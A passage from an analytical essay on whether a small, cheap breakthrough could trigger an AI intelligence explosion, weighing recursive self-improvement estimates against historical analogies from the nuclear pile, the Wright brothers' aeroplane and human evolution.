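In 2013 Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives this idea a more exact economic form. It models a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output for a 1% change in its input, and the product of the three strengths corresponds to k. If k is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute are fixed, while below 1 it slows unless they keep growing.

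The feedback in the model multiplies the rate of progress rather than the number of neutrons, and growth in staff and compute takes the place of the stray neutrons. If these outside inputs grow steadily and the strengths stay constant, the model's equations lead to the same formula as for a pile. In the long run, the feedback makes progress 1/(1 − k) times as fast as the inputs alone would make it.

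Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on an index that Epoch AI compiles from benchmark results. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That corresponds to a k of about 0.6, which would make progress two and a half times as fast in the long run but would not sustain it. They also find that the effect has been getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration very loose and said the most uncertain link was the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress.

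Other estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research, although two of the ranges extend below 1. Averaging across the branches, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now. They warn that the values may be too high, because compute grew rapidly in the same years and some of the apparent software gains may have depended on that growth.

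*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the return into two parts, efficiency and capability, and both must exceed 1. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says this figure should not be read as a probability.

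Fermi could distinguish 0.9994 from 1.0006, but the estimates for AI differ by a factor of five or more. Better measurements might not settle the matter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that returns over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns can change later.

Ord also points to the generation time, the time an improvement takes to go once around the loop. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. At three months each, 1,155 generations would take about 289 years, so an AI only just past the threshold would show no sudden jump. A sudden jump would require either a k well above 1 or a much faster loop. Some loops are fast, such as an agent rewriting the software that surrounds its model, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

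Slow generations also rule out Fermi's method of finding the threshold. At a k of 0.9 and three months per generation, 90% of an improvement's eventual effect would take about five and a half years to appear, and k would probably have changed by then. An AI threshold could therefore be harder to predict than the pile's was, but slow growth just above the threshold would give rivals years to respond.

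### Who would cross the threshold first

In the basic model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), more compute speeds up progress but does not change which side of the threshold a developer is on. That depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next, compared with how quickly research gets harder. One person with a better method of turning AI's work into better AI could therefore cross the threshold while labs with far more hardware remained below it.

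Crossing Burtsev's threshold first gives a developer little advantage if its growth is slow. Just above the threshold, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the underlying pace of research. A developer working at a thousandth of a lab's pace would therefore grow about a thousand times more slowly than a lab using the same method. Burtsev also shows that improvements shared between organisations can push a field over the threshold even when no member has crossed it alone. Suppose two labs each have a k of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a k of 1.1.

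The labs also have far more AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 to do one researcher's daily work. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did largely on its own, under only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

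An individual can still afford a good deal of AI help. The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents reached roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. A million dollars would cover about four and a half years of that use. A small developer can match one lab researcher's AI assistance, but frontier companies employ thousands, and their staff use new models before anyone else.

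Improving the model itself costs much more. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, argues that each major round of self-improvement needs a new training run, so available compute limits how fast the process can go. It estimates that training a human-level system takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. At about 7 × 10²³ operations per million dollars, one round would cost between $1.4 million and $140 million. The estimate assumes that human-level AI needs about as much compute as a brain uses in learning, so it would not apply to a new paradigm that needed far less.

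Experiments raise a similar problem. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, but a small developer would run short of compute for experiments long before a lab did. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, in which AI designs better chips and then helps to build more of them, but few people with a million dollars could take part in either.

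### What the bomb cost

The Chicago pile's threshold is distinct from the jump in explosive power that came three years later. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the need for a critical mass explains very little of this jump, since older explosives also worked by chain reactions. The new weapons used nuclear rather than chemical energy, and there is no natural energy source of intermediate power. She sees no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI.

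The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, or 23,000 times the budget of a small developer. Early nuclear weapons were also not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) estimates that an early 200-kiloton weapon cost about $25 million to produce, or $125 per tonne of TNT equivalent. Cost records for earlier explosives are sparse, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calls the evidence weak. Any cost parity was brief. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

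Critical mass may still help explain why the US government spent so much at once. A country couldn't buy a weak, cheap nuclear weapon first and improve it later. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* compares the bomb to toothpaste sold only in a large bucket. You would probably buy the bucket, but not if the shop also sold small tubes. AI models come in many sizes, and weaker ones already earn money, so companies have reasons to invest at each stage.

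A supporter of the last-straw theory would reply that cost is the wrong measure. The jump mattered because fission releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram as any chemical reaction, so one aircraft could carry explosive power that had previously required a fleet of more than two thousand. People could not have foreseen this from the cost per tonne or a graph of past explosives, but they could have from measurements of atomic masses, which show how much energy a uranium nucleus can release. On this view, people should ask how far today's AI is from what physics allows, and a large enough gap could produce a jump without any self-improvement, as Steven Byrnes expects.

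The reply is right about the bomb, but whether AI has a similar gap is disputed. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computation, which would leave enormous room for a better design. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* answers that ordinary computer circuits could not come close to that minimum and still work reliably. That objection concerns hardware, however, and a last straw would more likely be a better algorithm. On algorithms, the essay argues that evolution and human researchers have both converged on neural networks, which is suggestive but much weaker than a law of physics.

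Even a gap as large as the nuclear one did not favour people with little money. Szilard had the idea, and by 1939 physicists in several countries had the essential facts, but only a government could pay for the factories that separated uranium and made plutonium. That expense helped to protect the American lead until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with help from spies. Expense would not protect a lead based on an AI algorithm that one person could afford to build.

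## The Wright brothers' aeroplane

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, are the best-known case of people with little money beating a government project. On 17 December 1903, in the dunes near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, they made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane. Nine days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River for the second time in about two months.

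Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department, and *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* puts his spending at $73,000, including what he borrowed from the Smithsonian. The Wrights spent less than $1,000, according to a biography cited in *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017). In today's money, Langley spent roughly $2.7 million and the Wrights less than $40,000, although the Wrights' figure presumably leaves out several years of their own labour.

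### What the Wrights inherited and what they added

The brothers began with other people's gliders and data. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who died in a glider crash in 1896, had published tables showing how much lift a curved wing produces. Car makers had recently made petrol engines light enough to consider using in an aircraft.

The Wrights' most important addition was a way to steer. Their pilot could tip the nose up or down with an elevator at the front, swing it left or right with a rudder at the back, and use cables that twisted the wings to raise one and lower the other. Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines* calls this three-axis control the key innovation. Langley and his predecessors had wanted a machine that balanced itself while its engine carried a passenger through the air. The Wrights expected that a pilot would have to control theirs, and the National Park Service's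 *1903-The First Flight* reports that they made over a thousand practice glides before they tried an engine.

The Wrights' first glider didn't perform as Lilienthal's tables led them to expect, and they couldn't find a mistake in their own work. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel, measured the air pressure on curved surfaces at various angles and drew up a table to replace his. Wilbur's letters, in Smithsonian Education's *Research and Experiment*, show that he turned down an offer to help pay for this work because accepting would have led the brothers to neglect their business.

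The wind-tunnel data helped the Wrights design the first efficient aeroplane propeller, since the theory of ships' propellers was little help. Their engine was cruder and weaker than Langley's, but with good wings and propellers they needed relatively little power.

Control comes closest to being the last straw, but it was not enough by itself. By the autumn of 1902 the Wrights could steer a glider properly, but they still needed another year to design the engine and propellers. Their controls would not have saved Langley's aeroplane either. He had enlarged a small unmanned model that flew well, but according to a historian quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, the same structure could not hold together at four times the size.

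*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses the Wrights as an example of "secret sauce", because they did not succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of a plane that had failed. Langley's failure supports this point even better, because he enlarged a design that had worked. However, enlarging a language model has usually improved it, so AI developers have had much less reason than the Wrights to look for a different approach.

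### From 852 feet to 24 miles

The brothers took turns on 17 December, and the National Park Service gives these results:

| Flight | Pilot | Distance over the ground | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Orville | 120 feet | 12 seconds |
| Second | Wilbur | 175 feet | 12 seconds |
| Third | Orville | 200 feet | 15 seconds |
| Fourth | Wilbur | 852 feet | 59 seconds |

A strong headwind kept the distances short. Orville's telegram home, quoted by Wright State University Libraries (2017), gave their average speed through the air as 31 miles an hour, so the last flight passed through about half a mile of air. The same machine went seven times as far on its fourth flight as on its first, largely because the brothers were learning to handle it. A gust wrecked the machine later that day.

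The brothers spent the next two years in a cow pasture near Dayton, where they made 154 more flights. Wilbur flew the first full circle in September 1904. Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* describes the problem that troubled them longest, which was that the aeroplane sometimes failed to level out after a tight turn and slid into the ground. They studied this for about a year without success.

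Then, on 28 September 1905, they got lucky. Orville was turning when he began to drift towards a thorn tree. He pushed the nose down to land before he hit it, and the aeroplane started to level out. In a tight turn the lower wing had been moving too slowly to stay up, and diving restored its speed. Wilbur flew 12 miles the next day and more than 24 miles on 5 October. The best flight of 1904 had lasted a little over five minutes.

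This discovery is the part of the Wrights' story that looks most like a missing gear. It can be stated in one sentence, it cost nothing, and long flights followed within a week. A larger elevator, which the brothers had fitted farther forward a few weeks earlier, also helped. But the discovery was very useful only to the Wrights, because nobody else had an aeroplane that could make a tight turn. The frontier labs are in a similar position today, with nearly everything else in place. A small developer can get part of the way to that position by downloading a capable model that someone else has trained.

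### A lead of almost four years

At the end of 1905 the Wrights owned the world's only working aeroplane and were the only two people who could fly it. They then grounded it for two and a half years. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed*, they feared that anyone who saw the machine would copy it, so they refused to show it to a buyer without a large deposit. The War Department had already lost $50,000 on Langley's aeroplane and would not pay for something it hadn't seen. In late 1906 Wilbur was confident that nobody else would develop a practical aeroplane within five years.

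In 1903 the engineer Octave Chanute, a friend of the brothers, had already revealed part of their secret in France, in a lecture about their gliders with photographs. The French misunderstood what he described, and American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* (2025) says that no European pioneer stayed in the air for a full minute until November 1907. This supports the last-straw theory, because it shows that rivals can hear about a discovery and still take years to use it. Nobody was close behind the Wrights, although inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time.

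A public demonstration damaged their lead far more than the lecture had. In August 1908 Wilbur took off from a racecourse near Le Mans and flew two easy circuits in front of reporters and French aviators. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel eleven months later. In August 1909, 23 aeroplanes took part in a meeting at Rheims and broke all the Wrights' records for speed and altitude. The Wrights had lost their lead almost four years after their first practical aeroplane, but only one year after rivals saw it fly.

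Aircraft took longer to become useful. The US Army agreed to buy one in February 1908, just over four years after Kitty Hawk. Air forces used them in large numbers in the First World War, and an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping sixteen years after the first flight.

The Wrights never had a decisive advantage, although a British officer who saw Wilbur fly in 1908 said he had "a power which controls the fate of nations". Their 1905 machine could carry two men about fifty miles. To threaten a nation they would have needed a fleet, trained pilots and a factory, and the aeroplane did not help them get these or design a better aeroplane.

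Their patent offered a better chance of lasting control. In 1914 an appeals court ruled that their main American rival, Glenn Curtiss, had infringed it. Grover Loening, the Wright company's manager, thought Orville could have closed Curtiss down or bought him out, but Orville settled for a 20% royalty from all manufacturers. He sold the company in 1915 for a reported $1.5 million, about 1,500 times what the invention had cost. By then Curtiss was building better aircraft, partly because the lawsuits had taken up so much of Wilbur's time before his death in 1912.

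An AI developer would have one advantage over the Wrights, who had to reveal their machine to sell it. The developer could sell the AI's work, such as finished software, without telling anyone how it was made. The fact that the Wrights gained no lasting power from the aeroplane is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it might seem.

### Secrets in neglected fields

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on the facts about the Wrights in their 2021 exchange but drew opposite lessons from them. Yudkowsky saw the Wrights as a few people with a crucial secret, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of something important and knowable that hardly anyone knows. He pointed out that the prototypes they had built were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He argued that inventions often come from a corner of a large field where so few people are investing that nobody else is trying the same thing. If AGI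 comes from such a corner, the billions spent elsewhere in AI will not have produced an earlier, weaker version of it.

Christiano replied that the Flyer needed a lot of improvement before it mattered, and that this was closely connected to why so few people were working on it. As the machine improved, aviation became an industry, where small ideas rarely produce big wins. He was relying on the general claims that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work and that more people join in as the rewards grow. In his view, secrets like the Wrights' survive where a field is tiny and the invention is at first worth almost nothing.

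Wilbur's explanation was close to Christiano's. In 1900 he told his father that flight was almost the only great problem that had "not been pursued by a multitude of investigators", and that he was taking it up for pleasure rather than profit. Many more people took up the problem later. Meyer (2025), an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, finds in preliminary work that aeronautical patent filings rose sharply from 1906 to 1910, the years in which the Wrights lost their lead.

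But Christiano's test depends on how you define the field. The 1904 World's Fair in St. Louis offered a $100,000 prize in aeronautics, more than Langley's entire budget. The organisers wrote the rules assuming that every entrant would bring a balloon or an airship. Flight as a whole attracted plenty of money, but little of it went to heavier-than-air flight. Someone applying the test in 1900 could have concluded either that the field was too crowded for two bicycle makers or that it had plenty of room for them.

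Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a deeper objection during the same exchange. He accepted that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones, but he saw no law of nature requiring every first version to be weak. A prototype's power depends on how it works, and a prototype of general intelligence might be very powerful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that if new discoveries rarely have an immediate impact in other fields, there is probably some common reason, even if nobody has identified it. He started from an illustrative 5% chance of immediate impact and saw no reason to move far from it for AI. Bensinger thought such a base rate was almost irrelevant once you know you are building something like a new human mind.

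Which side is right depends on whether AGI will be an extension of today's systems. If it will, the record of other technologies is a good guide, and the Wrights are an exception from a small field. If AGI works on a different principle, that record is a much weaker guide.

### Neglected ideas in AI in 2026

Christiano's condition clearly holds for improvements to language models. Langley spent about seventy times as much as the Wrights, whereas OpenAI's yearly costs are about 84,000 times a small developer's whole budget. Thousands of well-paid people are looking for cheap ways to improve these models.

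The less popular directions are harder to judge. Small groups still work on methods that owe little to language models, such as learning algorithms copied from the brain. Flight was neglected partly because it promised little profit and partly because most people thought it was impossible. AGI can't be neglected for lack of profit, since everyone in the field knows how valuable it would be, but experts may still dismiss an idea that would work, as physicists dismissed the metal oxides that Bednorz and Müller tested.

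Investors do fund unproven ideas when they trust the people involved. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Safe Superintelligence, a ten-person company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised $1 billion. The most neglected ideas are probably those whose supporters have no established reputation.

Even a good idea from a neglected area of research would probably begin, like the 1903 Flyer, as something barely usable. The Wrights needed two more years and 154 flights to develop a practical aeroplane. Yudkowsky answers that software can improve much faster, because the owner of a working design can run it on a hundred times as much hardware. But a developer who had already spent $1 million would need to find $100 million to do that. The developer would have to convince an investor, and would face the Wrights' problem of proving that the machine works without revealing how.

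### Do small teams make the bigger discoveries?

The strongest statistical evidence for small teams comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which scored more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 on a "disruption index". A paper's score is (i − j)/(i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, j is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and k is the number that cite only its references. For example, a paper scores 0.4 if i is 60 and j and k are both 20. A score near 1 means that later authors treat the work as a fresh start, and a negative score means that they mostly treat it as an addition to earlier work.

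As teams grew from one member to fifty, the disruptiveness of their work fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Solo authors were about as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive papers. Most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so a preference for working alone among unusual people does not fully explain it.

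Later critics questioned the disruption index itself. A long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of the listed works, which lowers a paper's score even if the paper is just as original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) accounted for this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and found that larger teams had only a very small disadvantage. From eight authors upwards, disruption increased with team size.

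Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found another flaw. If a database is missing a paper's references, j and k are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once another paper cites it. They were disputing a claim that science has become less disruptive over time, but missing references would also distort comparisons of team size if they were more common among papers by small teams.

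Even if small teams make more disruptive discoveries, they can be well funded. Yudkowsky himself described AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go, as the work of about fifteen people using a large corporation's chips. A frontier lab can assign three people to an odd idea and, if it works, give them all the computing power they need to build it.

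## From apes to humans

The bomb, the superconductor and the aeroplane were machines or materials, and Bensinger doubted that they reveal much about building a new mind. Human evolution is a closer precedent. Humans are the only living species that does science, and supporters of the last-straw theory often treat human origins as their best evidence.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, a short time for evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains still have the same parts in much the same arrangement, although the human brain is about three times as large. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with sticks, but humans have built cities and landed on the Moon. Proponents of the last-straw theory conclude that a fairly small change to a mind can have enormous effects, and that today's AI might be one such change away from general intelligence.

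### How different the two brains are

| Measure | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 400 cm³ | about 1,350 cm³ | 3.4 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 28 billion | about 86 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | about 7.4 billion | about 16 billion | 2.2 |

The human neuron counts come from Azevedo and colleagues (2009), who broke down the tissue of four men's brains and counted the cell nuclei. Collins and colleagues (2016) found 3.7 billion neurons in one half of a chimpanzee's cortex, and the table doubles that number to cover both halves. The chimpanzee's total is estimated from the usual relation between brain mass and neuron number in primates. Humans fit that relation too, so in this respect the human brain is an enlarged primate brain.

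Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. In *New report*, a summary of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that the growth of human ancestors' brains is a sign of better wiring. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so brains would keep growing only if the benefit of extra tissue continued to outweigh its energy use, and he thinks improved wiring increased that benefit. Better food could have had a similar effect by making the energy easier to get.

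The genetic difference between humans and other apes looks small or large depending on how you count. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005) found about 35 million single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees, or 1.2% of the DNA it could line up, and a typical protein differed by only two amino acids. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo et al., 2025) found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another ape species. Most of these differences probably have no effect on the mind, and nobody knows how many do.

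One genetic change does resemble a last straw. Humans have a gene that chimpanzees lack, ARHGAP11B, which is a partial copy of an older gene. Florio and colleagues (2016) traced its effect on the brain to a change in a single DNA letter, which lets the gene increase the number of cells that produce cortical neurons. When Heide and colleagues (2020) added the gene to marmosets, the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers didn't let the pregnancies run to term, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been cleverer. Neanderthals had the gene too, and other genes unique to the human line also affect the number of neurons, so ARHGAP11B was at most one of several contributing changes.

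AI developers have already tried scaling up, the part of this change that is easiest to imitate. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year in the early 2020s, so it tripled about every nine months. Training compute is only loosely comparable to brain size, but no single tripling produced anything like the step from ape to human.

### What natural selection rewarded

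Christiano replied in his 2018 essay that how many descendants a chimpanzee leaves depends very little on its talent for engineering or teaching. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those talents could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once conditions changed and the talents began to help individuals leave more descendants, selection could improve them quickly. Selection also cannot favor a trait for its future benefits, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know even when their group gains a lot.

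On Christiano's account, a trait can improve smoothly while selection favours it, but other traits can jump. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily. The survey of past technologies fits his account, because the large jumps were concentrated in incidental features.

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that the reason for the jump matters less than what it revealed. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals could also build nuclear reactors. He inferred that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must be able to produce one that handles vastly more subjects, whatever traits selection favored. He agreed that the path to generality should look somewhat different when people aim for it, and that GPT-3 was already more general, in a shallow way, than an animal at a comparable stage. But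 he saw no reason to assume that this different path would be smooth.

He also accepted that a slightly worse human came first. *Homo erectus* made stone tools for well over a million years and spread across much of Africa and Asia, but had far less than a tenth of modern humanity's impact. Its small impact is a counterexample to Christiano's premise that a cruder version of a mind should have almost as big an effect.

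*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* adds that evolution changes each generation only slightly, so if ability rose sharply over a few generations, the range of possible minds must contain "cliffs", where a small change in design brings a large change in ability. Someone deliberately looking for the steepest improvement should be more likely to find a cliff than a process that reaches one by chance. A reader of the essay replied that there may have been no cliff, because if selection for intelligence began late, steady progress from then on would look sudden compared with the long period before it.

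The fossil record supports the reader's version on brain size. Volume rose from about 450 cm³ to 1,350 cm³ over some three million years, an average of 0.3 cm³ per thousand years. But skulls preserve little evidence of how those brains were wired, and the abrupt change was in what people did with them, mostly within the last 12,000 years.

### Can developers overlook an easy gain?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned both parts of Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* set out the limits of simple networks. Ngo also doubted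 that anyone would have predicted the benefits of cultural learning before seeing an example.

His more original point was that developers choose a score for training to raise, rather than designing a model's abilities directly. If the score rewards whatever is easiest to measure, and developers hope the resulting skills will carry over to everything else, they are in much the same position as natural selection was with handaxes.

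Ngo added that a late discovery could produce a bigger jump than an early one. If a new idea multiplies the value of computing power and everyone misses it for ten years, there will be far more hardware to apply it to when someone finds it. This supports the case for a sudden jump, but not for a small developer causing it, because whoever owns the hardware gets most of the gain.

Rohin Shah objected in the comments that natural selection had been selecting for something other than intelligence, and so hadn't made a mistake that developers might repeat. He compared it to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly. The student's algebra jumps only because he had been studying physics until then. Shah argued that to predict a jump in AI, Ngo would have to show that developers are not selecting for intelligence. Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people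 breed monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo was slightly inclined to disagree.

The exchange also showed that the analogy can be read in opposite ways. One commenter reasoned that Christiano's reply works only if the answer to both of Ngo's questions is yes, and so gave it a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) and Yudkowsky's argument 85%. Shah pointed out that a yes to the first question could equally support Yudkowsky, because if simple changes transformed apes, simple changes might also transform AI.

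Present-day AI offers some support to each side. Developers train heavily on problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI found that none of six models met its standard for real work, which suggests that the skills carry over imperfectly. But customers complain about what a model can't do, while chimpanzees had no need for physics. Ngo himself noted that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal has to survive on its own. Incomplete AI can therefore earn money, which gives developers a reason to look for the missing ability and the means to pay for the search.

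### Culture as the missing piece

Another explanation is that the crucial change was in what people learned from each other rather than in their brains. Our species is about 300,000 years old and the first cities about 6,000, so people with roughly our brains spent 98% of their history without cities. An intelligent person who lacks the knowledge others have built up can be quite helpless. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Burke and Wills ate the same nardoo plant as the Yandruwandha but didn't know how to prepare it safely.

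Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, both groups got about 68% right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. Many of the chimpanzees were adults, whereas the children's reasoning had years left to develop. The demonstrators were also human, which may have helped the children. The results therefore show that social skill comes early in human life, but not that it explains the whole difference between adult humans and apes.

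Dean and colleagues (2012) used a three-stage puzzle box to test whether groups of chimpanzees and children could build on what their members had learned. Each stage depended on the one before and gave a better reward. After some 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours, and the children taught and copied one another. Chimpanzees do have some of this ability. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 of them a task that none solved in three months, and 14 learned it after a trained chimpanzee showed them how.

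People can even improve a technology without understanding it. Derex and colleagues (2019) had chains of five volunteers adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, with each person inheriting the previous person's settings. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the later volunteers understood the physics no better than the first.

Accurate copying may explain why such a process could start suddenly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − p) people before someone gets it wrong, the same formula as for neutrons in a pile below its critical point. Ngo cites research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland in which raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain, from 10 people to 20. Suppose each generation also invents new skills equal to 5% of the previous generation's stock. With 90% copying, the stock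 shrinks by 5% a generation, but with 96% copying it grows by 1%. At that growth rate and 25 years a generation, the stock would take about 1,700 years to double, so a species could cross the threshold for growth long before it did anything remarkable.

However, culture alone can't produce human intelligence. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, learned to communicate with hundreds of symbols, and *Missing gear for intelligence* cites him as a sign that small adjustments can greatly improve an ape's mind. He still fell far short of a human child with the same opportunities. Children who grow up without human company also fail to develop normal abilities. Yudkowsky accepted that the culture they miss is an important gear, but he thought people could redevelop this "soft-software" fairly quickly, unlike the brain's own methods.

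If achievement depends on brain multiplied by culture, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper raises this problem and uses a 1999 chess match to argue for the individual brain's share. Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Minds evidently don't combine well, but Kasparov also benefited from culture, because he had studied more than a century of other people's games.

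### What this would mean for AI trained on human text

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues from the cultural explanation that AI will not repeat the human jump. In a species without culture, what an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans escaped this limit, and their learning accumulated over thousands of years. AI developers have never faced it, because they can train a model on what earlier generations wrote and build the next model from the last one's parameters.

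*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that a trait can distinguish modern humans without having caused their success. Chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks their ancestors had an unused potential for harmlessness. Children's talent for absorbing knowledge may likewise have evolved after culture had become valuable.

The two explanations have opposite implications for the last-straw theory. If culture was the main cause, language models have already received most of the benefit, and there is no second leap of that kind to come. If the crucial change was in the individual brain, today's models may have acquired humanity's accumulated knowledge without the kind of thinking that produced it. Adding that thinking could then have a faster effect than it had in apes, who had to build up the knowledge from nothing.

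AI still largely lacks one part of culture, the ability to retain and share what individuals learn. A deployed model usually loses what it works out during a job unless someone saves notes or uses the results in later training. A cheap, reliable way for many copies to pool their experience could be a cultural last straw, but it would favour the frontier labs because the benefit depends on how many copies are at work.

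### The argument from von Neumann

Comparing people with each other avoids some of the difficulties of comparing them with apes, because people share a species and often an education. Wei Dai's argument about John von Neumann is appealing for this reason, since von Neumann's brain must have been built much like those of less productive professors. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes the same case with Albert Einstein, who in 1905 explained Brownian motion, proposed that light comes in quanta and introduced special relativity while working full-time at the Swiss patent office. Einstein's brain hadn't needed three times as much training as an ordinary physicist's to do this.

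A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias asked how many copies of von Neumann it would take to match everyone else working on AI, and guessed fewer than ten, possibly one. Hanson's view implies a much larger number, because he thinks a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules and that no single change would improve them all.

Large differences in output can come from modest differences in ability. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that producing a scientific paper requires success at about eight separate things, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop. Someone 50% better at each would produce about 26 times as much, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. This explains how people with similar brains can have such different careers, but it doesn't show whether one adjustment could improve all eight abilities. Part of the gap may come from how people assign credit.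 The blog The Intrinsic Perspective points out that von Neumann didn't invent the "von Neumann architecture" for computers.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* compares the argument to looking at two rocket cars, one of which is broken. Their designs are almost identical but their speeds are very different. A mechanic might close the gap in an afternoon, while an engineer who started with an ordinary slow vehicle might need two centuries to match the working car's speed. Similarly, a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but nobody expected AI to reach genius soon after it surpassed the dead. Christiano made a related point in reply to a question about von Neumann. If people differ mainly because of harmful mutations, we can learn from the gap between them how much damage a fault can do, but little about how hard the healthy design is to invent.

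This objection is strong unless today's AI is itself a broken rocket car, as the last-straw theory implies. We can't tell from its speed, because a broken rocket car can move at the same pace as a good cart.

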